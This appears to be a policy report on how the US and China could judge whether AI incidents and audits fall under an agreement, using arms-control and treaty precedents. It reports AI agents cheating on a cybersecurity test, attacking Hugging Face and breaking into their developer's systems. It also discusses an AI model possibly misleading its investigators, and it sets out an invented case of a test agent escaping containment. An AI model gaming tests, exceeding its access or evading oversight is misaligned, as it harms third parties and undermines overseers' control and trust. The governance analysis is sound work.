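The declaration did not settle whether China had reported the outbreak on time, and WHO still depended on China for most of its information. WHO also could not control how countries responded. It advised against travel restrictions, but the United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China.

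An AI agreement could match the speed of this procedure by appointing the official and the roster before any incident occurs. It could also include the intermediate level that the committee wanted, for incidents that might turn out to be serious. But the United States, which has left WHO, would be unlikely to accept a similar official who could overrule its objections.

### A commission that rarely gets permission

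The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which began work in 1991, has 15 members who can investigate alleged serious violations of the laws of war. Its authority comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. More than 70 countries have accepted that authority in advance, and any of them can ask the commission to investigate another country that has done the same. In all other cases, the governments concerned must consent.

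In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The charity called for the commission to investigate. The commission offered its services, but neither the United States nor Afghanistan gave the necessary consent. The American military conducted its own investigation.

The commission's only well-known investigation came in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine destroyed a vehicle of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which was monitoring the fighting, and killed a paramedic. The OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic inquiry, which concluded that the vehicle had probably hit a recently laid mine and that the OSCE was not the intended target. The OSCE could easily agree to the inquiry because it was the victim and wanted to know what had happened.

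The need for consent explains the refusal over Kunduz but does not fully explain why the commission has been so inactive. Countries that accepted its authority in advance could have used it against one another, but apparently none has. Governments may hesitate to start a procedure that others could later use against them. Neither the United States nor China has accepted the commission's authority in advance.

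### Outside investigators at OpenAI

No treaty provides for neutral fact-finding about AI incidents, but companies have begun to invite outsiders to investigate. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI asked three researchers from nonprofits to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

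OpenAI set many of the terms of the investigation. The researchers could study the agents' logs only in its San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August, for a total of six days. The company chose the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

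The report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes its own limits in detail.

| | What the investigators had | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the records from 7 July onwards | Earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
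| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Whether agents had changed or deleted any before OpenAI copied them, though the investigators thought major changes unlikely |
| Records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning | Small parts missing from most transcripts |
| Analysis | Help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack | Whether the model had misled them |
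| OpenAI's response | Answers from OpenAI's staff | The company's own report, which they did not see before publication |

The researchers tested whether OpenAI had left out important records by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is useful, although OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

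The researchers had too little time to read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze them. The AI made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think that the model would sabotage this investigation but expected the risk to grow, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

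Even with these limits, the researchers could answer whether anyone had ordered the attack, a question that might stall a joint group of American and Chinese engineers. They found that nearly all, and perhaps all, of the agents had started with tasks from the cybersecurity test. The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness in the software they were testing. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, these findings would have been good evidence that the attack was an accident.

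Beijing would still have had reasons to doubt them. OpenAI chose the investigators, who came from American organisations and wanted companies to keep inviting them. Wijk and colleagues admit that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Under the Espoo procedure, by contrast, Ukraine could choose only one of the three experts and had no right to edit their opinion.

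Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, also criticized the narrow scope. He told The Indian Express that the investigation covered a small part of what happened, and that the break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important. OpenAI published its own, less detailed account of the whole two months. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also have trade secrets to protect.

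METR has since proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. They should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This access would help them find out why a model misbehaved. To decide whether an incident falls under a reporting agreement, they would usually need only proof that an AI agent was responsible, the instructions it received, and a record of what it did.

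### Who could decide for Washington and Beijing?

A neutral body for AI incidents would need people who can understand the evidence, access to the developer's records, and enough independence that both governments would believe its findings. Both governments would also have to agree to the body before an incident, because afterwards one of them would probably have a reason to refuse. There are three candidates, each with different weaknesses.

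| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access to evidence | Acceptable to both governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Strong in some members | Members are government bodies | Depends on agreements with companies | Unlikely, as China is not a member |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Strong in research, untested in investigations | Experts serve as individuals | None | Unlikely, given American opposition |
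| Roster of experts agreed in advance | Depends on who is on it | Each government can reject names | Whatever the agreement grants | Possible |

The network of national AI institutes began in 2024 as a group of government bodies that test AI models. Its members include institutes from the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. They have run joint tests, and some of their staff could read an agent's logs competently. But China would be asking a group that includes an American government agency to judge an American incident. The network could admit a Chinese institute, but then both parties to the dispute would be members. It would be more useful as a source of testing methods and individual experts.

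The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel has 40 members, with a limit on how many can come from one country. It summarises research each year and has no authority to examine a company's records. Giving it that authority would require a new mandate. China generally favours a large role for the UN in AI policy, but the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 and would probably oppose a new mandate.

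With a roster of specialists, governments would not have to agree on an institution. Each government could propose specialists from other countries and remove any names it objected to. After an incident, each would choose one person from the list, and those two would choose a president, as under the Espoo Convention. If a government refused to choose, someone else would have to choose for it. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already helps when parties to a dispute cannot agree on who should appoint arbitrators, and the United States and China are both members of the Court.

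Finding the specialists would be difficult. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI agents have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. Excluding all of them might leave nobody who could interpret the logs. The Espoo approach of applying strict conditions only to the president is more practical, provided the other two members disclose their connections.

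Access would be even harder to arrange, because being on a roster gives experts no right to enter a company's offices. Each government would need a domestic law or a binding contract that obliged its developers to cooperate. The OpenAI investigation offers a usable arrangement, in which experts read the records on the company's premises and take no copies away. The company could object to publishing a secret, but it should not choose the dates under investigation or edit the finding on whether the incident falls under the agreement. If the experts reported only that an AI agent had caused the intrusion and that nobody had ordered it, they would reveal little about how the model works.

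Even a cooperative investigation takes time. Four weeks passed between the researchers' first evening at OpenAI and the publication of their report, and Cotra said they understood some of the main points only on their last day there. The parties would therefore need a provisional notice immediately, and the neutral body could decide afterwards whether the agreement covered the incident.

The United States and China are more likely to accept advice than a binding decision, since both opted out of binding settlement under the nuclear notification convention. Advice might also achieve more than it did at Bystroe, where complying with the finding would have required Ukraine to stop work on a shipping route it badly wanted. A government that lost a dispute about reporting would only have to hand over information, most of which the experts would already have seen. A government with something to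 hide would therefore resist before the experts saw the records, so the agreement should let the experts reach a finding without that government's cooperation, using the victim's evidence and taking the refusal into account.

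## Who decides what an audit or inspection may reach

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs and to let inspectors verify compliance. American satellites then photograph a new data centre near Guiyang with enough power for a run well over the limit. China says the site streams video and is therefore outside the agreement. Inspectors could check this by going in, but China says the agreement gives them no right to.

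After an incident like the one in Chengdu, experts can examine the evidence before deciding whether the agreement applies. In an audit dispute, somebody has to decide whether inspectors may examine a site, record or model whose contents are still unknown to outsiders. The agreement therefore has to settle how much suspicion justifies an inspection, and what happens when the governments deciding the matter disagree.

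### Votes to stop and votes to start

The *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member country request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, including undeclared sites. The convention's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote within 12 hours of receiving the request that it is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Neither the country that made the request nor the country under suspicion can vote.

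Under this red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless a set majority stops it. Because of the word "clearly", doubt about scope is not a ground for stopping an inspection. After receiving the inspectors' report, the council reviews whether the request was within the convention's scope and whether the requesting country abused its right. If there was abuse, the council considers whether that country should pay some of the costs.

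The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if a set majority approves it. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the treaty text from CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to carry out the treaty. If fewer than 30 vote yes, preparations stop. The requesting country must base its suspicion on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on its own technical intelligence, such as satellite images.

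Once inspectors are at work, they send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the treaty lets the inspection continue unless a majority of the council, 26 members, votes to end it. More intrusive steps need fresh approval. Drilling for evidence underground, for example, needs 26 votes in favour.

An evenly divided council would produce opposite results under the two rules. The table applies each treaty's proportion to a hypothetical council of 40 governments.

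| Rule | Votes needed | 20 for, 20 against | 12 for, 8 against, 20 abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light (chemical weapons) | 30 against, to stop it | Inspection goes ahead | Inspection goes ahead |
| Green-light (nuclear tests) | 24 in favour, to start it | No inspection | No inspection |

Both treaties measure the required majority against the council's whole membership, so an abstention helps whichever side the voting rule already favours. A government that trades with both countries in a dispute may prefer to abstain. If both countries sat on the chemical weapons council, 39 members could vote, and an inspection would go ahead if nine of them declined to vote against it. On the test-ban council, 49 could vote, and an inspection would be blocked if 20 of them declined to vote for it.

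The United States and China have bargained over a voting threshold like this before. In the last weeks of the test-ban negotiations, the draft required a simple majority of 26 votes, China wanted two-thirds, or 34, and they settled on 30. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which is one reason it has not entered into force, so nobody has yet used its inspection procedure.

A body with only two member governments could not produce a majority when they disagreed. If Washington wanted to inspect the data centre near Guiyang and Beijing objected, the vote would be one to one. Under a red-light rule, every inspection either government requested would go ahead, and under a green-light rule, none would without the consent of the government being inspected. The two governments would have to add other members, appoint someone neutral, or find a method that needs no vote.

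### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The chemical weapons rule strongly favours the country that asks for an inspection, yet no government has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have had ample grounds for suspicion. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the country's civil war.

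Governments had less confrontational ways to investigate. The convention's organisation sent fact-finding teams to Syria with the Syrian government's consent, and in 2018 its members voted to let it identify who was responsible for attacks. When a nerve agent poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury that year, Britain invited the organisation to test samples on British soil rather than demanding an inspection in Russia.

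A challenge inspection could also leave the requesting country worse off. That country has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal an intelligence source. The suspected country learns of the request at least 12 hours before inspectors reach its border, and the convention's detailed rules allow up to 108 more hours before they enter the site. If the evidence is gone by then, the suspected country can point to a clean report, and the requesting country may be accused of abusing the process. The requesting country may also face a demand for inspections of its own laboratories in return. No country has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, so the first request would look especially hostile.

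These reasons are plausible, but there isn't enough evidence to rank them. Fear of an inspection may also have deterred some countries from cheating, although it evidently did not prevent the attacks in Syria.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections without a vote, an accusation or evidence of wrongdoing. Each side listed its missile sites, and the other could inspect them at short notice up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Washington and Beijing could agree on similar quotas for data centres, which would make inspections routine. But the quotas would cover only listed sites, so the dispute would start again if China had left the Guiyang site off its list.

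### Twenty-four days in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with unlisted sites by setting a deadline. Its text, which the UN Security Council (2016) reproduces, laid down a procedure for places that Iran had not declared:

1. The IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, explained its concern and asked Iran for clarification.
2. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the IAEA could request access in writing, with reasons. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern.
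3. If they had not settled the matter within 14 days of the request for access, a Joint Commission had up to seven days to act. Its eight members were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.
4. By consensus or by at least five votes, the commission would "advise" on the means needed to resolve the concern.
5. Iran would carry out those means within three more days.

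The periods of 14, seven and three days added up to a maximum of 24 days, but the first step had no time limit, so the whole process could take longer. The commission could also vote to recommend other means instead of a visit. But Iran had agreed in advance to follow the commission's advice, whereas Ukraine had never agreed to follow the experts' opinion on the Bystroe Canal.

A decision needed five votes, so the five Western members could act without Russia, China or Iran if they all agreed. In an analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Alterman warned that three members could join Iran to block a decision, leaving only four votes. He also thought that the IAEA might refuse to seek access, or that Iran could delay an inspection substantially.

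The deal left in place the IAEA's other rights, which had no such deadline. In January 2020 the agency asked for access to two undeclared sites under a separate agreement, the Additional Protocol. Iran agreed only in August. Inspectors still found traces of processed uranium, which can survive for years.

Records of AI training may not survive a delay of one day. An engineer can copy one terabyte of model weights over a ten-gigabit connection in less than 15 minutes and delete the original even faster. An AI agreement with a 24-day procedure would need a separate duty to preserve records from the moment of the request. The inspected company could give the inspectors hashes of its logs on the first day, while the governments argued about access.

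### The two sites in North Korea

In 1993 the IAEA won nearly every argument about the scope of an inspection in North Korea but still did not get access. North Korea's safeguards agreement, which took effect in April 1992, allowed the agency to check that the country was not diverting nuclear material to weapons. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples did not match that account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency could not rule out undeclared plutonium, whether grams or kilograms.

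The agency suspected that two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre held nuclear waste that could settle the question. Officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground level.

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea, which reaches places or information beyond those open to routine inspections. The agency had never before used this power at an undeclared site, according to another IAEA account. Article 73 of North Korea's agreement with the agency allowed such an inspection if the agency "considers" that the country's information is inadequate, which left that judgement to the agency rather than to the country. Article 77 required North Korea's consent to the extra access and sent disagreements to arbitration. But Article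 18 let the agency's Board of Governors call for action without waiting for arbitration if it found the action "essential and urgent". The board made that finding on 25 February.

| North Korea's objection | The IAEA's answer |
|---|---|
| The sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work | A military site is not exempt if the agency has reason to think it relevant |
| The agency had used information from a third party | Its own samples had already raised doubts, so it could not ignore the information |
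| A joint American and South Korean exercise had put the country in a "state of semi war" | This did not suspend the agreement |
| North Korea was withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect, three months after notice |

The agency also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of the agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

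North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but continued to argue about the scope of inspections. The IAEA refused to let progress in North Korea's talks with another country determine what it could inspect. By December 1993, the agency had carried out no inspections since September. In a document published by the United Nations (1994), North Korea argued that the United States had agreed to limit any inspection to confirming that nobody had diverted material since February 1993. That limit would have excluded the question about 1990. An agreement between the United States and North Korea in October 1994 postponed the full accounting for years. Inspectors never completed it, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

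The board did have the useful authority to find that it was "not able to verify" North Korea's declaration, regardless of what was in the building. An agreement on AI could let a neutral body make the same finding when a country refuses an inspection. If China kept inspectors out of the data centre near Guiyang, the body could report that nobody had been able to check for a banned training run, without having to claim that one was under way. The United States could then respond to that finding.

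### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

A government may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out, because a chemical plant or a data centre contains many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect such secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected country protect sensitive installations and information "not related to this Convention". The country must still make every reasonable effort to show compliance in some other way, and the inspectors' report assesses how much access and cooperation they received.

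The test-ban treaty gives the inspected country more discretion, allowing it to take measures it "deems necessary" to protect national security. This makes a refusal hard to challenge, as with self-judging security exceptions. But no country may use this right to conceal a violation, and a country that restricts access must try to demonstrate compliance by other means.

The chemical weapons rules list practical measures, and most of them have a possible counterpart for AI.

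| In a chemical weapons inspection | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment and displays | Keep model weights and source code hidden, and run the inspectors' tests on the company's own machines |
| Test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Report only whether a training run passed the agreed limit |
| Let inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random | Let inspectors choose a random sample of the computing jobs |
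| Admit a single inspector to the most sensitive areas | Let one inspector read the unedited record |

At Guiyang, inspectors could count the chips and pick 200 jobs at random from the past six months. China could show how many chips each job used and for how long, with customers' names removed. The records for streaming video would look very different from those for a training run that occupied thousands of chips for weeks. The check would still depend on a complete job list, so inspectors would want to compare the list with the site's electricity use.

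### How the European Union decides that a model is covered

The EU already has an authority that decides which AI models are subject to its strictest rules. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, these are general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Articles 51 and 52 set out how a model comes under the rules:

1. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.
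2. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.
3. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold or that nobody reported. It can act by itself or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users.
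5. After a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

Above the threshold, the developer bears the burden, much as those who want to stop an inspection bear it under a red-light rule. A company that does not report such a model is still subject to the rules, because the Commission can designate the model when it finds out. Below the threshold, the Commission bears the burden.

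Once a model is covered, the Commission can evaluate it to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. Under Article 92 it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It must state its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect any trade secrets they obtain, but a company has no general right to refuse access on grounds of secrecy.

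The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, so judges have the final say on scope. This arrangement works because a developer that wants European customers has to accept European law. The United States and China share no market regulator or court, and the US government would be unlikely to see a Commission decision as neutral between an American company and the EU. The two countries could still adopt a similar presumption, that the agreement covers every data centre above a certain size unless officials show otherwise. China could then no longer keep a site outside the agreement by saying nothing about it.

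### Audits that American companies have promised

In the United States, companies have more control over what outsiders examine. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

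The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The standard is therefore what the company intended, so an auditor could confirm that an alarm worked as designed but have no mandate to ask whether the design was adequate. The accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", but the published summaries give no threshold for a frontier model, so the company decides which of its models the auditor sees.

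The accord also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, even though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited.

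An earlier framework, set out in an executive order of June 2026, has similar limits. The order asked developers to give the government early access to their latest models, with a central role for the National Security Agency, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). It applies to "covered frontier models" (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Because the review is voluntary, a developer that disputed whether its model was covered could decline to take part.

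Trump's order on terminology, signed the same day as the accord, may matter more for scope. It directs officials to draft a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. Congress would have to pass the definition before it became law, but even a draft would give China the first official American text on what an "SI incident" might involve.

State laws can make audits mandatory, as Illinois's SB 315 does for safety audits. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, which may partly answer Desai's question. Crowell & Moring also note that the FRONTIER Act before Congress includes independent third-party evaluation. However, a domestic audit does not give foreign governments a right to the results. An international agreement would have to require each country to share them, or at least to confirm that the audit took place.

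Two companies have promised more continuous access by embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who already works inside a company does not have to persuade it to let them in when they suspect a problem. But the pledges are voluntary, and the company can still decide which systems the evaluator may see, as OpenAI did for the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Letting evaluators publish a list of what they requested but did not receive would be a useful safeguard.

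### A draft treaty that counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, so its draft is much stricter than anything either government has proposed.

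The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a facility open to monitoring. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore take too long to complete a banned run.

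Countries would declare their clusters, and a technical body created by the agreement would verify the declarations. The draft also allows challenge inspections when a country suspects a hidden site. Whether the agreement covers a known cluster depends mostly on counting, which leaves much less to argue about than terms like "systemic risk" or "frontier model" do.

The parties would still have to agree on when separate machines form a single cluster. Ten clusters of 16 chips in different buildings would each be at the limit, but they could work together as one if the connection between them were fast enough. The parties would also have to agree on how many H100s a new Chinese chip counts as. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

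### Military systems and unreleased models

Any audit agreement that the United States and China might sign would probably exclude military systems. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If each government decides what counts as military, it can exempt a data centre by giving the army an office there.

The nuclear rules offer two ways to limit military exemptions. In North Korea, the IAEA maintained that a site's military character did not exempt it from inspection, because what mattered was whether it held relevant material. Standard safeguards agreements let a country withdraw nuclear material for some military uses, such as submarine reactors, but only after arranging the period and circumstances with the agency. Under a similar AI agreement, China could exclude a military data centre if it declared the site and its total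 number of chips. American officials would not learn what the chips were used for, but they would know how much computing power was outside the agreement and could object if that amount suddenly doubled.

As with the EU's incident rules, an audit duty that begins when a model goes on sale may never cover a model that a company uses only internally. Internal models can be the most capable ones, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model. An agreement could instead start the duty when a training run passes a certain size, whether or not the developer plans a release. Foreign inspectors would not know about a secret model, but they could see a large data centre from above and ask what was trained there.

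Companies would object that this exposes their most valuable secrets before they have earned anything from them. The objection is stronger against a rival country's inspectors than against a domestic regulator. Using inspectors from third countries, who work on the company's premises and report only whether a run exceeded the limit, would remove much of the concern. They would learn less than the Commission can demand under Article 92.

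### When better methods outdate the threshold

A threshold in training operations becomes less accurate as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a certain capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t months it needs

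C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

For a capability that needed exactly 10²⁵ operations at the start, two years would reduce the requirement as follows.

| Halving time | Operations needed after 24 months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²³ | 28 times |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 8 times |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 times |

In every row, a model with the same abilities would fall well below the threshold for the EU's presumption. The estimate is based on older language models, and progress since then may have been faster or slower. A training threshold also misses abilities that a finished model gains from more computing time on each task.

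Lowering the threshold also brings in cheap models that pose little danger, built by universities and small companies, so someone has to decide when and how far to change it. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member governments can block, and it can designate a dangerous model in the meantime. Scher and his co-authors would let their technical body adjust the limits under the supervision of member governments.

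If an agreement between the United States and China required both governments to approve every change to a threshold, the one whose companies benefited from an outdated threshold could keep it by refusing to discuss a change. The agreement could instead lower the threshold on a yearly schedule unless both governments agreed to skip a reduction.

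## One AI incident under four procedures

This case is invented. On a Monday morning, an AI company in State A is testing an agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The agent gets out of the test network through a misconfigured connection and enters the computers of a firm in State B that supplies hospitals with medicines and surgical equipment. The firm's ordering system slows for six hours, so hospitals phone in urgent orders. As far as anyone knows, nobody is hurt.

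A's government calls this an ordinary security fault. It has some grounds for this, since the supplier had not installed a software update and a human intruder could have used the same gap. The two countries have promised to report "serious AI incidents" to each other, and A argues that an ordinary fault is not one.

The evidence reaches the two governments at different times. The supplier notices the slowdown within an hour. That evening its engineers find a login from a rented server in A and tell B's government. The developer finds the agent's traffic on Tuesday and tells A's government that night. According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, if B had China's rules and the slowdown was serious enough to fall under them, the supplier would have to report it within four hours, or within one hour if the supplier counted as critical infrastructure. B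 would then know something was wrong more than a day before A did, although A is the one that may have to report.

### What each procedure produces

The table counts Monday as day 1 and assumes that both countries follow the rules of each procedure.

| | Self-judgment | Decision instrument | Joint inquiry | Neutral determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The supplier sees slow service; A knows nothing | The same | The same | The same |
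| Day 3 | A knows an agent did it, but sends nothing | A's officials work through the questions | B asks for a meeting about the login | B asks for a ruling |
| Day 15 | B has closed the gap and thinks a person broke in | B has an alert, unless A denied that AI was a cause | Engineers have matched the two sets of records | Experts are reading the records |
| Day 60 | No change, unless somebody leaks | B can dispute particular answers | They agree on most facts but not on the label | Experts give their opinion on coverage |
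| Who can block | A | A, through a single answer | Either government | Neither can stop the inquiry, but A can withhold records |
| Result | No report | Probably an alert | B learns about the agent, without a ruling | A ruling, too late to help with repairs |

Under self-judgment, A's description of the incident settles whether the agreement covers it. A court limited to good-faith review would probably accept that description, since an honest official could have chosen the same words. If the agreement required reasons for a refusal, as the treaty in Djibouti v. France did, B could ask whether an automated system was involved, provided it thought to, and A would have to answer, refuse or lie.

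*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers a nearly ready-made set of questions for the decision instrument. Its eight criteria sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that justify sharing information ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). Gomez, Harré and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The supplier's case would go roughly as follows.

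| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, from the developer's records; the supplier's records cannot show it |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military? | No |
| 3. Did the AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable: the agent left its test network, but staff could shut it down |
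| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Perhaps; the developer would know |
| 5. Has it done severe harm? | No |
| 6. Does containing it take more than one country? | Partly: A stops the agent and B closes the gap |
| 7. Has it done permanent harm that spreads across borders? | No |
| 8. Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others may share? | Yes |

These answers lead to an alert. If officials decided that the developer had lost control, they would escalate the incident immediately at the third question, whatever the harm. If A denied that AI was a cause, its officials would discard the incident at the first question. Which of these three outcomes occurs depends on records that only the developer has. Gomez and colleagues tested a real loss-of-control case involving an autonomous agent, and the result was an alert.

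The event can be both an ordinary security fault and an AI incident, so A's label should not settle the first question. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without that malfunction. The missing update and the runaway agent both meet that test.

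Two proposals written for the United States and China would treat the case differently. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* suggests a report within 48 hours if an AI system causes losses above $200,000 or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The six-hour slowdown would meet the second condition if a medical supplier counts as critical infrastructure and a slowdown counts as a serious disruption. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* limits incidents to events that endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". The supplier's case would probably fall outside that definition.

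A joint inquiry could help B establish that an agent was responsible, which A would find hard to deny once the engineers had compared the developer's log with the supplier's. A might prefer this to a formal report because it could privately promise to repair the test network, as navies changed their practices without admitting a violation. But A can decline to share the log, and B can reject any account that clears A.

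Only neutral determination can settle whether the incident is covered if A objects. Expecting a decision by day 60 is optimistic. The experts on the Bystroe Canal took more than a year, although the outside researchers at OpenAI finished in four weeks with the company's cooperation. In the meantime, other suppliers in B may be running the same unrepaired software.

None of the procedures reliably gets a warning to B by Wednesday. If the decision instrument used time limits like those for disease outbreaks, A would have until Friday night to report the incident.

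### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the agent belongs to A's armed forces. The usual model for the US–China channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow created in 1987 to exchange messages about arms control at any hour. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) sees a problem with this model: each government had the information it needed because it was reporting on its own weapons, but companies usually hold the information about AI. A military agent avoids this problem because A's government knows what happened almost as soon as the operators do.

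In the military case, A has the information but is much less willing to share it. It would invoke security under a self-judging clause, keep its engineers away from a joint inquiry and refuse neutral experts. The eight questions would not help either, because Gomez and colleagues accept the exclusions in existing law, though they propose none of their own. They discarded their military test case because of those exclusions.

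Yet a misunderstanding could do the most damage here. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese experts warned that a government might have only minutes to decide whether a military AI intrusion was an attack. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very grave consequences, possibly including cyberattacks. According to Bessent's account in The Straits Times, Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This promise could make an accident harder to explain, because a government that believed it might conclude that somebody had ordered the intrusion.

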